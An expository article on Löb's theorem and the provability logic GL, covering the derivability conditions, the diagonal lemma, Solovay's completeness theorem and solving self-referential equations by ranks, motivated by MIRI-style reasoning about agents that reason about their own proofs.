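# Using Löb's theorem and provability logic to reason about AI systems that reason about themselves

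## Provability, self-reference and Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. If a theory of arithmetic proves "if p is provable, then p is true" for some statement p, then it also proves p itself. Löb proved this in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). In the 1970s logicians condensed the theorem and the facts behind it into a modal logic called GL. AI researchers have since applied both to programs that reason about programs like themselves. By 2015 the theorem appeared so often in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. His short answer, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output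 as part of the world, as a self-modifying agent has to.

Löb's theorem says that ordinary arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of p, then p" only when p is already a theorem, in which case the principle adds nothing. This looks wrong at first, because a mathematician who learns that arithmetic proves a statement will believe the statement, and one would expect arithmetic to prove the matching principle about itself for every p. Explaining why it doesn't requires some machinery, all of it elementary.

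### Formal theories and Peano Arithmetic

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a program be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A program can then also check whether a finite list of sentences is a proof. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof, and "PA ⊢ p" means "p is a theorem of PA".

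PA is Peano Arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Its language has a sign for zero, a stroke for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. A few axioms define how the next-number operation behaves and how to compute sums and products one step at a time. For example, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The rest are induction axioms. If 0 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property the language can express, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

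The arguments below use PA, but they also work for any theory with mechanically checkable axioms that contains enough arithmetic, including the set theory mathematicians use for nearly everything else. A designer therefore cannot avoid the theorem by giving a machine stronger axioms.

### How arithmetic can express "p is provable"

PA's vocabulary covers numbers and has no words for sentences or proofs. Kurt Gödel's way round this, in 1931, was to give every expression a number. In the scheme of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol first gets a code: 1 for the zero sign, 2 for the stroke, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for =, and so on. A string of symbols then becomes a product of primes in which the codes are the exponents. The sentence 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 5, 1, so its number is

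2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

The numbers grow fast. The sentence 0′ = 0′ (one equals one) has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5⁵ × 7¹ × 11² = 47,643,750. But it only matters that the code exists. Every number factors into primes in just one way, so codes can also be decoded. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it stands for symbol 1 followed by symbol 2, which is 0′.

A proof is a finite list of formulas, so the same coding can give each proof a number too. Checking a proof is then a calculation on numbers, which PA's language can express as a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y. Prov(y) is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", which means that the formula with number y has a proof. □p abbreviates Prov(⌜p⌝), where ⌜p⌝ is the number of p.

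A program can decide Prf(x, y) for any particular x and y. It can therefore confirm that p has a proof by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes the check, but if p has no proof, the search runs forever. □p is also a different kind of claim from "PA ⊢ p", which is a statement about PA made from outside. □p is a sentence inside PA that makes a claim about numbers, as "there is a prime greater than 100" does, and PA may or may not be able to prove it. Löb's theorem is about how far □p and "PA ⊢ p" can differ.

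### The three derivability conditions

The proof of the theorem uses only three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them, for all sentences p and q:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ p, then PA ⊢ □p. (Whatever PA proves, PA also proves to be provable.)
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). (If an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is the consequent.)
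- **D3.** PA ⊢ □p → □□p. (If p is provable, then it is provable that p is provable.)

D1 holds because a proof of p has some definite number n, and PA can verify by a finite calculation that n codes a proof of p. D2 holds because a proof of p → q followed by a proof of p becomes a proof of q when q is added as the last line. D3 is D1 as a theorem inside PA about all possible proofs, and it takes the most work to establish. Löb derived it from simpler conditions. The sentence □p has the form "some number passes a certain check", and PA proves, for any check of that sort, that if a number passes it, then PA has a proof that it does.

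D1 applies only to theorems. It is easy to misread as the much stronger implication p → □p, which, if it held for every sentence p, would mean that every truth of arithmetic has a proof. PA proves this implication only for certain sentences, including those of the form "some number passes this check".

Some formulas that do not express provability also satisfy the three conditions. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, a study of how the theorem came about, give the trivial formula x = x as an example. This does not matter for Löb's purpose, because he needed conditions that every reasonable formula for provability satisfies, and the theorem holds for the other formulas too. The argument also applies to anything else that satisfies the same conditions and allows the same kind of self-reference.

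### The diagonal lemma

The self-reference comes from the coding. The diagonal lemma, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives a full proof, runs as follows. For every formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ C(⌜D⌝).

For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to the claim that S has the property.

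D cannot contain the numeral for its own number, because in the usual codings a sentence's number is larger than any number whose numeral appears in it. D instead contains a recipe for computing its number. The recipe uses one mechanical operation, which takes the formula with number n and replaces its variable with the numeral for n. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from applying this operation to x has property C". Let k be the number of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k).

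D means that the result of substituting k into formula number k has property C. Formula number k is B(x), and substituting k into B(x) gives B(k), which is D. So D is true exactly when D has property C. The substitution is a finite calculation that PA can carry out, so PA proves this equivalence.

Gödel chose "x is not provable" for C and got a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is true.

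### Henkin's question

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered the opposite choice of C, "x is provable", which gives a sentence H such that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. He asked whether H is provable or undecidable in PA. Intuition doesn't settle the question, since H seems to be true if it has a proof and false if it has none.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. His criterion was loose: any formula would do if PA proves it of exactly the numbers of its own theorems. That lets in contrived cases. One of them, which Henkin himself suggested, is "x is provable and x is not t", with t chosen so that it is the number of the very sentence one gets by putting t in for x. That sentence includes the claim that t is not t, and PA refutes it. A similar trick with "x is provable or x is t" produces a sentence that PA proves. In a review of 1954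 Henkin objected that such formulas express something other than provability, even though they pick out the same numbers, and that the question about the ordinary formula was still open. (The first of the two contrived formulas breaks D2, as Halbach and Visser note, though nobody had yet formulated the conditions.)

Löb settled it the next year by showing that, for the ordinary formula, H is provable. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, but a referee pointed out that the method proved something far more general. When Visser later asked, Henkin confirmed that he had been the referee.

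### The theorem and its proof

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if PA proves P, it also proves that any sentence implies P. So PA proves □P → P exactly when it proves P.

The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then P". This gives a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → P. Every line in the table is a theorem of PA.

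| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Ψ → (□Ψ → P) | line 1, left to right |
| 3 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)) | D1 applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | D2 applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □(□Ψ → P) → (□□Ψ → □P) | D2 |
| 6 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | D3 |
| 8 | □Ψ → □P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □P → P | the theorem's hypothesis |
| 10 | □Ψ → P | lines 8 and 9 |
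| 11 | Ψ | line 10 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 12 | □Ψ | D1 applied to line 11 |
| 13 | P | lines 10 and 12 |

The first eight lines hold for any sentence P, whether or not it is true or provable. They show that if Ψ is provable, so is P. The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9, to go from "P is provable" to "P". PA has then proved that if Ψ is provable, P holds. This statement is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ, then proves that Ψ is provable, and therefore proves P.

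Henkin's question is now a special case. From H ↔ □H it follows that □H → H, and so PA proves H.

The same pattern gives a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb added to his note at the referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds and its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A could be any sentence, every sentence is true. The paradox arises because ordinary speakers accept, for any A, that if A is true then A, which is line 9 of the table with truth in place of provability. PA does not prove line 9 for every P, so the argument works in PA only for those P for which line 9 has been proved.

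PA also proves Löb's theorem about itself, in the form

PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

Halbach and Visser apply Löb's theorem to its own formalisation, which is shorter than repeating the whole table inside a box. Let L be the displayed sentence. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show PA ⊢ □L → L. We therefore assume □L and also □(□P → P), the antecedent of L. By D3, □□(□P → P). By D2, that and □L give □□P. By D2 again, □□P and □(□P → P) give □P, the consequent of L. With P as a variable, L is the characteristic axiom of GL.

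### An unproved conjecture

Let P be Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Then □P → P means "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". No number theorist would dispute this. It leaves open whether the conjecture is true, and it seems like something one could establish by thinking about PA's axioms in general, without reasoning about primes.

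Suppose somebody proved □P → P in PA. Let Ψ be the sentence equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, Goldbach's conjecture holds". Lines 1 to 8 are already available, and the new proof supplies line 9. Line 10 follows and is equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ is provable. By D1 there is then a proof of □Ψ, and lines 10 and 12 give Goldbach's conjecture. A program could print the complete PA proof by filling in the thirteen lines. That proof would contain no number theory beyond what the proof of □P → P used, so proving □P → P must have been as hard as proving the conjecture itself.

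Likewise, a proof in PA of □¬P → ¬P would yield a refutation of Goldbach's conjecture. If PA proved both □P → P and □¬P → ¬P, it would prove both P and ¬P. So if PA is consistent, it fails to prove at least one of these harmless-looking sentences.

These implications can be true even when PA cannot prove them. For example, a strengthened form of the finite Ramsey theorem, a statement R about patterns in large finite sets, is true, but PA does not prove it. Since R is true, □R → R is also true. But PA cannot prove this implication, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove R.

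### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Now let P be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. An implication with a false consequent is equivalent to the negation of its antecedent, so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. This is the statement that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent, abbreviated Con(PA). In an example from the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof".

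When P is ⊥, Löb's theorem implies that if PA ⊢ Con(PA), then PA ⊢ ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA ⊢ □P → P, and consider the theory PA + ¬P, PA with the negation of P as an extra axiom. It proves ¬P, so it proves ¬□P, "PA does not prove P". PA fails to prove P exactly when PA + ¬P is consistent, so PA + ¬P proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, which holds for this theory too, it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬P to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves P.

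Gödel saw part of this long before Löb. In a 1933 note, which Halbach and Visser quote, he remarked that a theory containing arithmetic cannot have "if p is provable, then p" as a general law about its own proofs, because the case where p is 0 ≠ 0 would give a proof of consistency. This rules out the general law but leaves open which of its instances the theory can prove. Löb's theorem shows that it can prove only those in which p is already a theorem.

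### Consistency, soundness and PA+1

The general law, called the reflection principle, is the schema □p → p, with one instance for each sentence p. It has to be a schema because Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so PA has no single sentence that means "everything PA proves is true". The instances taken together are the nearest substitute.

The schema tries to capture soundness. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, and consistent if it proves no contradiction. Every sound theory is consistent, because no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the added axiom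 is then false. A program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and stops when it finds one will never stop, yet the theory proves that it will. An agent that reasoned in this theory would therefore be wrong about the behaviour of a simple program, even though it would never contradict itself.

The same theory, PA + ¬Con(PA), shows that a theory can prove □p without proving p. It proves its own inconsistency but does not prove a contradiction. This cannot happen in PA, because PA is sound: whenever it proves □p, it also proves p. But that is a fact about PA seen from outside, and it does not mean that PA proves □p → p for every p.

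By Löb's theorem, a system can prove the reflection principle □p → p only when it can prove p itself, as with 2 + 2 = 4, and then the principle is unnecessary. The principle would be useful for inferring p from □p without a proof of p in hand, for example when one knows only that some proof exists.

A natural response is to add the missing truths as axioms. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom Con(PA), PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom Con(PA+1), and so on. This helps with Goldbach's conjecture P. With □ still meaning provability in PA, PA+1 proves □P → P. If PA proves P but P is false, then some even number is a counterexample. A finite check confirms that it is one, so PA also proves ¬P. PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the proof is in PA+1 while □ refers to provability in PA.

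The gain has two limits. The first is that PA+1 does not prove every instance of reflection for PA, because consistency is weaker than soundness. Let p be □⊥, the false sentence "PA is inconsistent". The instance is then □□⊥ → □⊥. Since PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, proving this instance would mean proving ¬□□⊥, which says that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. But PA+1 is inconsistent exactly if PA refutes the added axiom, which is what □□⊥ says. So ¬□□⊥ states that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 cannot prove that unless it is inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PA is consistent but cannot rule out that PA proves the false sentence □⊥.

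Second, Löb's theorem still applies to a theory's own proofs, whatever the theory proves about weaker ones. Instead of extending PA step by step, one could add every instance of □p → p at once. The resulting theory proves the consistency of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and every later theory in the sequence, since reflection takes □□□⊥ to □□⊥, then to □⊥, then to ⊥. But the formula for provability in this new theory differs from the □ in its axioms. The three derivability conditions hold for the new formula too, so the theory proves "if p is provable in this theory, then p" only when it proves p.

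## Writing a self-referential claim in modal logic and solving it

The thirteen-line proof of Löb's theorem needs only the derivability conditions, propositional logic and one sentence from the diagonal lemma. The logic GL leaves out everything else about arithmetic, and it is simple enough that we can answer questions like Henkin's by calculation. We write the self-referential sentence as an equation, work out a few rows of truth values, and read off an equivalent sentence that doesn't refer to itself.

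### The axioms and rules of GL

The formulas of GL contain letters (p, q and so on) that stand for arbitrary sentences, the contradiction ⊥, the usual propositional connectives, and □. It is handy to write ⊤ for ¬⊥, and ◇A for ¬□¬A, which means that A is consistent with the theory. In the presentation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms are all formulas of three kinds:

- propositional tautologies, including those with boxes in them, such as □p → □p
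- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

There are two rules. From A and A → B one may infer B, and if A is a theorem of GL, then so is □A. The second rule is D1, the second axiom is D2, and the third is Löb's theorem as PA proves it about itself. (The formula first appeared in 1963 in a paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which had nothing to do with arithmetic.)

D3 is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Let B be the formula A ∧ □A. If A and □B hold, then □A also holds because B implies A, and so B holds. GL therefore proves A → (□B → B). Putting a box on this theorem and distributing it gives □A → □(□B → B). The third axiom turns □(□B → B) into □B, and □B implies □□A. GL therefore proves □A → □□A, which is D3.

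The logic also lacks the axiom □A → A. Adding it would make every formula a theorem, including ⊥, because the second rule would give □(□A → A), Löb's axiom would then give □A, and the new axiom would give A. Logicians who use □ for knowledge usually adopt □A → A, because what one knows is true. Their results about knowledge therefore don't carry over to provability.

### Solovay's theorem

A formula such as □p → □□p has no definite meaning until we choose a sentence for p to stand for. *Provability interpretations of modal logic* (Solovay, 1976) makes this precise. A reading assigns a sentence of PA to each letter, turns ⊥ into 0 = 1, leaves the connectives unchanged, and turns □A into the arithmetical sentence "the reading of A is a theorem of PA". Since PA has infinitely many sentences, a formula with letters has infinitely many readings.

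**Solovay's theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves every reading of A.

The direction from GL to PA is easy. PA proves every reading of GL's axioms, and the rules preserve this, so each theorem of GL yields infinitely many theorems of PA. The converse is surprising. If GL fails to prove A, then for some choice of sentences PA fails to prove the corresponding reading of A. GL therefore already proves every propositional principle about provability whose readings are all theorems of PA.

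If GL doesn't prove a formula, PA fails to prove at least one of its readings, but we can't tell which from GL alone. For example, GL doesn't prove the formula p, but PA proves many of its readings, such as 2 + 2 = 4. A formula with no letters, like ¬□⊥, however, has only one reading, so PA proves that sentence exactly when GL proves the formula. This case matters most for self-reference, because the solutions of the simplest equations contain no letters.

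### Models

To show that GL does not prove a formula, one gives a model in which the formula is false. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds each world "sees", and a truth value for every letter at every world. The connectives work as usual within each world. □A is true at a world when A is true at every world it sees. If a world sees no worlds, every □A is trivially true there, including □⊥.

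In the models of GL, the relation is transitive, meaning that if u sees v and v sees w, then u sees w. It also has no infinite ascending chain, which is an endless path on which each world sees the next. So no world sees itself, because repeating that world forever would form such a path.

The second condition makes Löb's axiom true. Suppose □A is false at a world w. Then w sees a world where A is false. From there, we can keep moving to a world that the current one sees and where A is false, as long as there is one. This path must end at a world v where A is false but every world v sees makes A true. So □A is true at v and A is false, which makes □A → A false at v. By transitivity w sees v, so □(□A → A) is false at w. Therefore, □A is true at every world where □(□A → A) is true.

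In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL is complete for these models, even when they are restricted to finite trees. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when it is true at every world of every finite, transitive tree in which no world is accessible from itself.

If □p ∨ □¬p held for every sentence p, PA would settle every question. This formula fails in a model with three worlds, where the root sees one world at which p is true and another at which p is false. Neither □p nor □¬p is true at the root, so GL does not prove the disjunction. By Solovay's theorem, there is then an arithmetic sentence S for which PA does not prove "S is provable or refutable in PA". By D1, a proof or refutation of S in PA would give a proof of that disjunction, so PA neither proves nor refutes S and is therefore incomplete.

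Solovay had to turn such a drawing into sentences of PA. *The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) gives the construction. It numbers the worlds of the tree from 1, with 1 as the root, and adds a world 0 that sees all of them. It then defines a function h that starts at 0 and goes through the proofs of PA in order. If h is at world w, and the current proof shows that h does not end at some world u that w sees, then h moves to u. The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. Since the tree is finite, h must settle somewhere. It can't settle at any world but 0, because it would have moved there only if PA had proved that it does not settle there, and PA would then have proved something false. So h never moves. But PA cannot prove that h does not end at a given world of the tree, since such a proof would make h move. Solovay reads p as the sentence "h ends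 at one of the worlds where p is true". PA can then prove the reading of each formula that is true at w from the assumption that h ends at w. If A is false at the root, PA can't prove the reading of A, because it could then prove that h does not end at the root.

### Ranks

For formulas without letters, a structure simpler than a tree is enough. The rank of a world is the number of steps in the longest path from it along the relation. A world that sees nothing has rank 0. A world of rank n sees at least one world of each lower rank, because its longest path passes through one of each, and it sees none of rank n or higher.

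The truth of a letterless formula at a world depends only on the world's rank. This holds for ⊥, which is false everywhere. If it holds for A and B, it also holds for A → B and for □A, which is true at rank n exactly when A is true at every rank below n. So we can replace every tree with a single line of worlds 0, 1, 2, …, in which each world sees all the lower ones. When a letterless formula is true at every rank, it is a theorem of GL and its reading is a theorem of PA.

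The formula □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. It is true at exactly the ranks below n, so □⊥ is true only at rank 0, and □²⊥ is true at ranks 0 and 1. Combining these formulas can pick out particular ranks. For example, □²⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ is true only at rank 1. Any pattern of truth values that stops changing at some rank corresponds to a combination of these formulas, so one can turn a finished table back into a formula.

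With letters in the formula this breaks down, since two worlds of the same rank can differ over whether p is true.

### The fixed-point theorem

Gödel's and Henkin's sentences solve the equations p ↔ ¬□p and p ↔ □p, respectively. The diagonal lemma guarantees that equations of this kind have solutions in PA, but the sentences it produces are enormous and uninformative. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently found a theorem that gives shorter, more informative solutions. Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, calls it the most striking application of modal logic to provability.

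**Fixed-point theorem.** Let A be a formula in which p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula H, which doesn't contain p and has no letters that are not in A, such that GL proves

⊡(p ↔ A) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H),

where ⊡X abbreviates X ∧ □X.

So p satisfies the equation here and at every world seen from here exactly when p is equivalent to H at all of these worlds. If PA proves the equation for a sentence S, then by D1 PA also proves that the equation is provable, so PA proves S ↔ H. The formula H is the fixed point of A. It is itself a solution, and any other solution is equivalent to it.

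Uniqueness comes from the condition on p. At rank 0 every box is true, whatever is inside it. If p occurs in A only inside boxes, the value of A at rank 0 doesn't depend on p, so the equation fixes p there. At rank 1 the boxes depend only on values at rank 0, which are now settled, so the equation fixes p at rank 1 as well, and so on upwards. Two solutions must therefore agree at every world, and by Segerberg's theorem GL proves them equivalent. (The argument is the same on a tree with other letters in the formula, once one has fixed the values of those letters.)

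Without the condition, both existence and uniqueness can fail. Every sentence solves p ↔ p, and no sentence solves p ↔ ¬p, which is the liar paradox. A sentence can safely refer to its own provability, but a bare p on the right-hand side would make it refer to its own truth.

Japaridze and de Jongh point out that the theorem is in one sense a negative result. Self-referential equations in GL cannot produce sentences with essentially new properties, because H could always have been written down directly. Such sentences have to come from claims that GL cannot express, for example that one statement has a shorter proof than another.

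### Solving an equation by ranks

When p is the only letter in an equation, the argument for uniqueness also gives a way to solve it. The article *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* on Arbital, a site of mathematical explanations, presents this method as a table with one row per rank.

1. At rank 0, mark every box true. Work out the right-hand side and give p that value.
2. At each later rank, mark a box true if what is inside it was true at all lower ranks, and false otherwise. Work out the right-hand side and give p that value.
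3. Stop when all the boxes have the same values as in the row before.
4. Write down a combination of the formulas □ⁿ⊥ with the same pattern of values as p.

The procedure always stops. Once a box is false at some rank, it is false at all higher ranks, so each box changes value at most once. If no box changes from one row to the next, none will change again. The values in an equation with n boxes therefore stop changing by rank n.

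**Gödel's sentence** satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. At rank 0, □p is true, so p is false. At rank 1, □p is false because p was false at rank 0, so p is true. □p stays false at every higher rank for the same reason, so p stays true.

| Rank | □p | p, i.e. ¬□p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

Here p is false at rank 0 and true at every other rank. □⊥ is true only at rank 0, so the solution is ¬□⊥. PA therefore proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. Since PA cannot prove Gödel's sentence, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

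**Henkin's sentence** is p ↔ □p. At rank 0, □p is true, so p is true. That makes □p true at rank 1, so p is true there too, and the same step repeats at every higher rank.

| Rank | □p | p, i.e. □p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |

The solution is ⊤, which agrees with Löb's answer to Henkin. In the table, the rule for rank 0 decides the matter.

A sentence p that asserts its own refutability satisfies p ↔ □¬p. At rank 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. At every rank above 0, □¬p is false because ¬p is false at rank 0, so p is false.

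| Rank | □¬p | p, i.e. □¬p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false |

The solution to p ↔ □¬p is □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". We can check this using the first equation. Negating both sides gives ¬p ↔ ¬□¬p, so ¬p is a Gödel sentence and must be equivalent to ¬□⊥, which makes p equivalent to □⊥.

### Equations with other letters

The fourth equation, p ↔ (□p → q), contains a second letter, so a table by rank no longer covers every case. Arbital gives a substitution method that does. For an equation with one box, the method first replaces the whole box with ⊤, then substitutes the result for p inside the original box. Here, the first step gives ⊤ → q, which is equivalent to q. The second step replaces p with q in □p, giving the solution □q → q.

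This works because the substitution doesn't change the truth value of the box. Let D be the formula inside the box. If □D is true at a world, it is also true at every world seen from there, so at those worlds p has the value that the equation gives when the box is ⊤. Substituting that value for p inside the box therefore makes no difference. If □D is false, there is a last visible world where D is false, meaning that D is true at every world seen from it. □D is true at that world and at all the worlds it sees, so the substitution makes no difference there either. D is still false at that world, and the box is still false at the original one. The same two steps give the earlier answers. In ¬□p, for example, replacing the box with ⊤ gives ⊥, and putting ⊥ inside the box gives ¬□⊥. If there are several boxes, the procedure is repeated to remove them one at a time.

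We can also check the answer directly in GL. Let H be □q → q. Löb's axiom gives □H → □q. Conversely, q implies H, so □q implies □H. Since □H and □q are equivalent, □H → q is equivalent to □q → q, which is H. So H satisfies the equation.

A sample line of worlds, with arbitrary values for q, shows the two sides agreeing:

| Rank | q | □p | p, i.e. □p → q | □q | □q → q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
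| 1 | false | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false | true |

On any such line p is false at one rank at most, the lowest at which q is false.

This equation defines the sentence Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, with q in place of P. Ψ is equivalent to □P → P, the theorem's hypothesis, which is why the proof reaches Ψ two lines after introducing that hypothesis. Substituting ⊥ for q recovers Gödel's equation and its solution, since □p → ⊥ is ¬□p and □⊥ → ⊥ is ¬□⊥.

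The theorem also covers several equations at once, provided that all the unknowns occur only inside boxes. Suppose p is equivalent to the provability of q, and q to the unprovability of p:

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

| Rank | □q | □p | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

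So p is □⊥ and q is ¬□²⊥. Systems like this one describe programs whose choices depend on proofs about each other.

### From ranks to truth

A table gives p different values at different ranks, but a sentence of arithmetic is simply true or false. Its truth value in arithmetic is the one that persists at high ranks. PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false in arithmetic. PA is also sound, so it does not prove the false sentence □⊥, which makes □²⊥ false. Repeating this step shows that every □ⁿ⊥ is false. At a high enough rank, every □ⁿ⊥ in the solution is false too, so the solution as a whole has the same value there as in arithmetic.

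PA proves a letterless sentence when it is true at every rank. PA+1 has the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which excludes rank 0, so PA+1 proves a letterless sentence when it is true at every rank from 1 upwards. In general, PA+n proves exactly the letterless sentences that are true at every rank from n upwards.

| Equation | Solution | Ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 | In arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | F, T, T, T | true; PA+1 proves it, PA does not |
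| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | T, T, T, T | true; PA proves it |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | T, F, F, F | false; PA+1 refutes it, PA does not |
| q in the pair above | ¬□²⊥ | F, F, T, T | true; PA+2 proves it, PA+1 does not |

Rank 0 corresponds to the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), whose added axiom is □⊥. This theory proves the letterless sentences that are true in the first row, and it is wrong about three of these four sentences.

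Solovay proved a second theorem for formulas with letters, about truth instead of provability. Every reading of □p → p is true, because PA is sound, though GL does not prove the formula. Solovay showed that adding the reflection axioms □A → A to the theorems of GL, and dropping the rule that puts a box in front of a theorem, yields all the formulas whose readings are always true. The rule must be dropped because it would derive □¬□⊥, which is false, from ¬□⊥, which is true. A formula A can also be tested mechanically, by taking the reflection axiom for each subformula of A that begins with a box and checking whether GL proves that these axioms together imply A. The solution to the fourth equation, □q → q, passes trivially because it is itself a reflection axiom, so it is true whatever q stands for.

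### What the calculations cost

Unlike PA, GL is decidable. A program can determine whether GL proves any given formula by searching for a finite tree in which the formula is false. The search needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, though it may take exponential time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory, and many complexity theorists believe that some of those problems have no fast solution.

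Letters make the problem difficult. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that it is already PSPACE-complete for formulas with a single letter, while a program can decide letterless formulas in polynomial time. The tables above cover the letterless case.

### Quantifiers

GL can express a claim about finitely many agents by listing them. A claim about every member of an infinite family needs a quantifier, and then most of these methods fail. For example, PA can prove A(n) for each number n without proving that A holds of every number. Let A(x) be "x does not code a proof of ⊥". PA proves each A(n) by checking n, but the general statement is PA's consistency, which PA does not prove.

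Adding quantifiers to GL in the obvious way produces a logic that lacks the fixed-point property and misses some principles PA can prove. In 1986 Valery Vardanyan proved that no program can even list the quantified formulas that PA proves under every reading. A program can list the theorems of any system with mechanically checkable axioms and rules, so no such system has exactly these formulas as its theorems. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge later extended the result to many other theories. Ana Borges and Joost Joosten avoid the problem by restricting the language to "and", ◇ and "for all", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Their fragment is decidable, but it has neither negation nor implication, so it can't express an equation like Gödel's.

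### Agents with different theories

Solovay's theorem does not depend much on PA. Japaridze and de Jongh give three conditions that suffice for a theory to have GL as its logic of provability: it is strong enough, a program can list its axioms, and it is sound. Set theory meets them, and so do many theories weaker than PA. This is convenient for analysing an agent, because an equation has the same solution whichever of these theories the agent uses. But GL does not distinguish between the theories. If one agent reasons in PA and another in set theory, a single □ is ambiguous between provability in PA and provability in set theory.

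A single box can sometimes express provability in more than one theory. PA+1 proves A exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → A, so □(¬□⊥ → A) expresses provability in PA+1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula for an agent that searches for proofs in both PA and PA+1. In a table, the formula is true at a rank when A is true at every lower rank except 0. Similarly, □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → A) expresses provability in PA+n, so GL is enough to analyse agents whose theories differ only by consistency axioms of this kind.

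Other pairs of theories need a second box. Let □ stand for provability in one theory and △ for provability in the other. Both obey the laws of GL. If either theory proves a sentence, the other proves that it does, which gives □A → △□A and △A → □△A. These principles hold for any pair of the usual theories, but any further axioms depend on the pair. If □ refers to PA and △ to the set theory ZF, the only further axiom is △(□A → A), which says that ZF proves that if PA proves A, then A is true. The resulting logic fits every pair of sound theories in which the second proves all the reflection axioms of the first. In 1998 Japaridze and de Jongh could list six such logics for natural pairs of theories, all of them decidable, and named a general classification as one of the most challenging open problems in the field.

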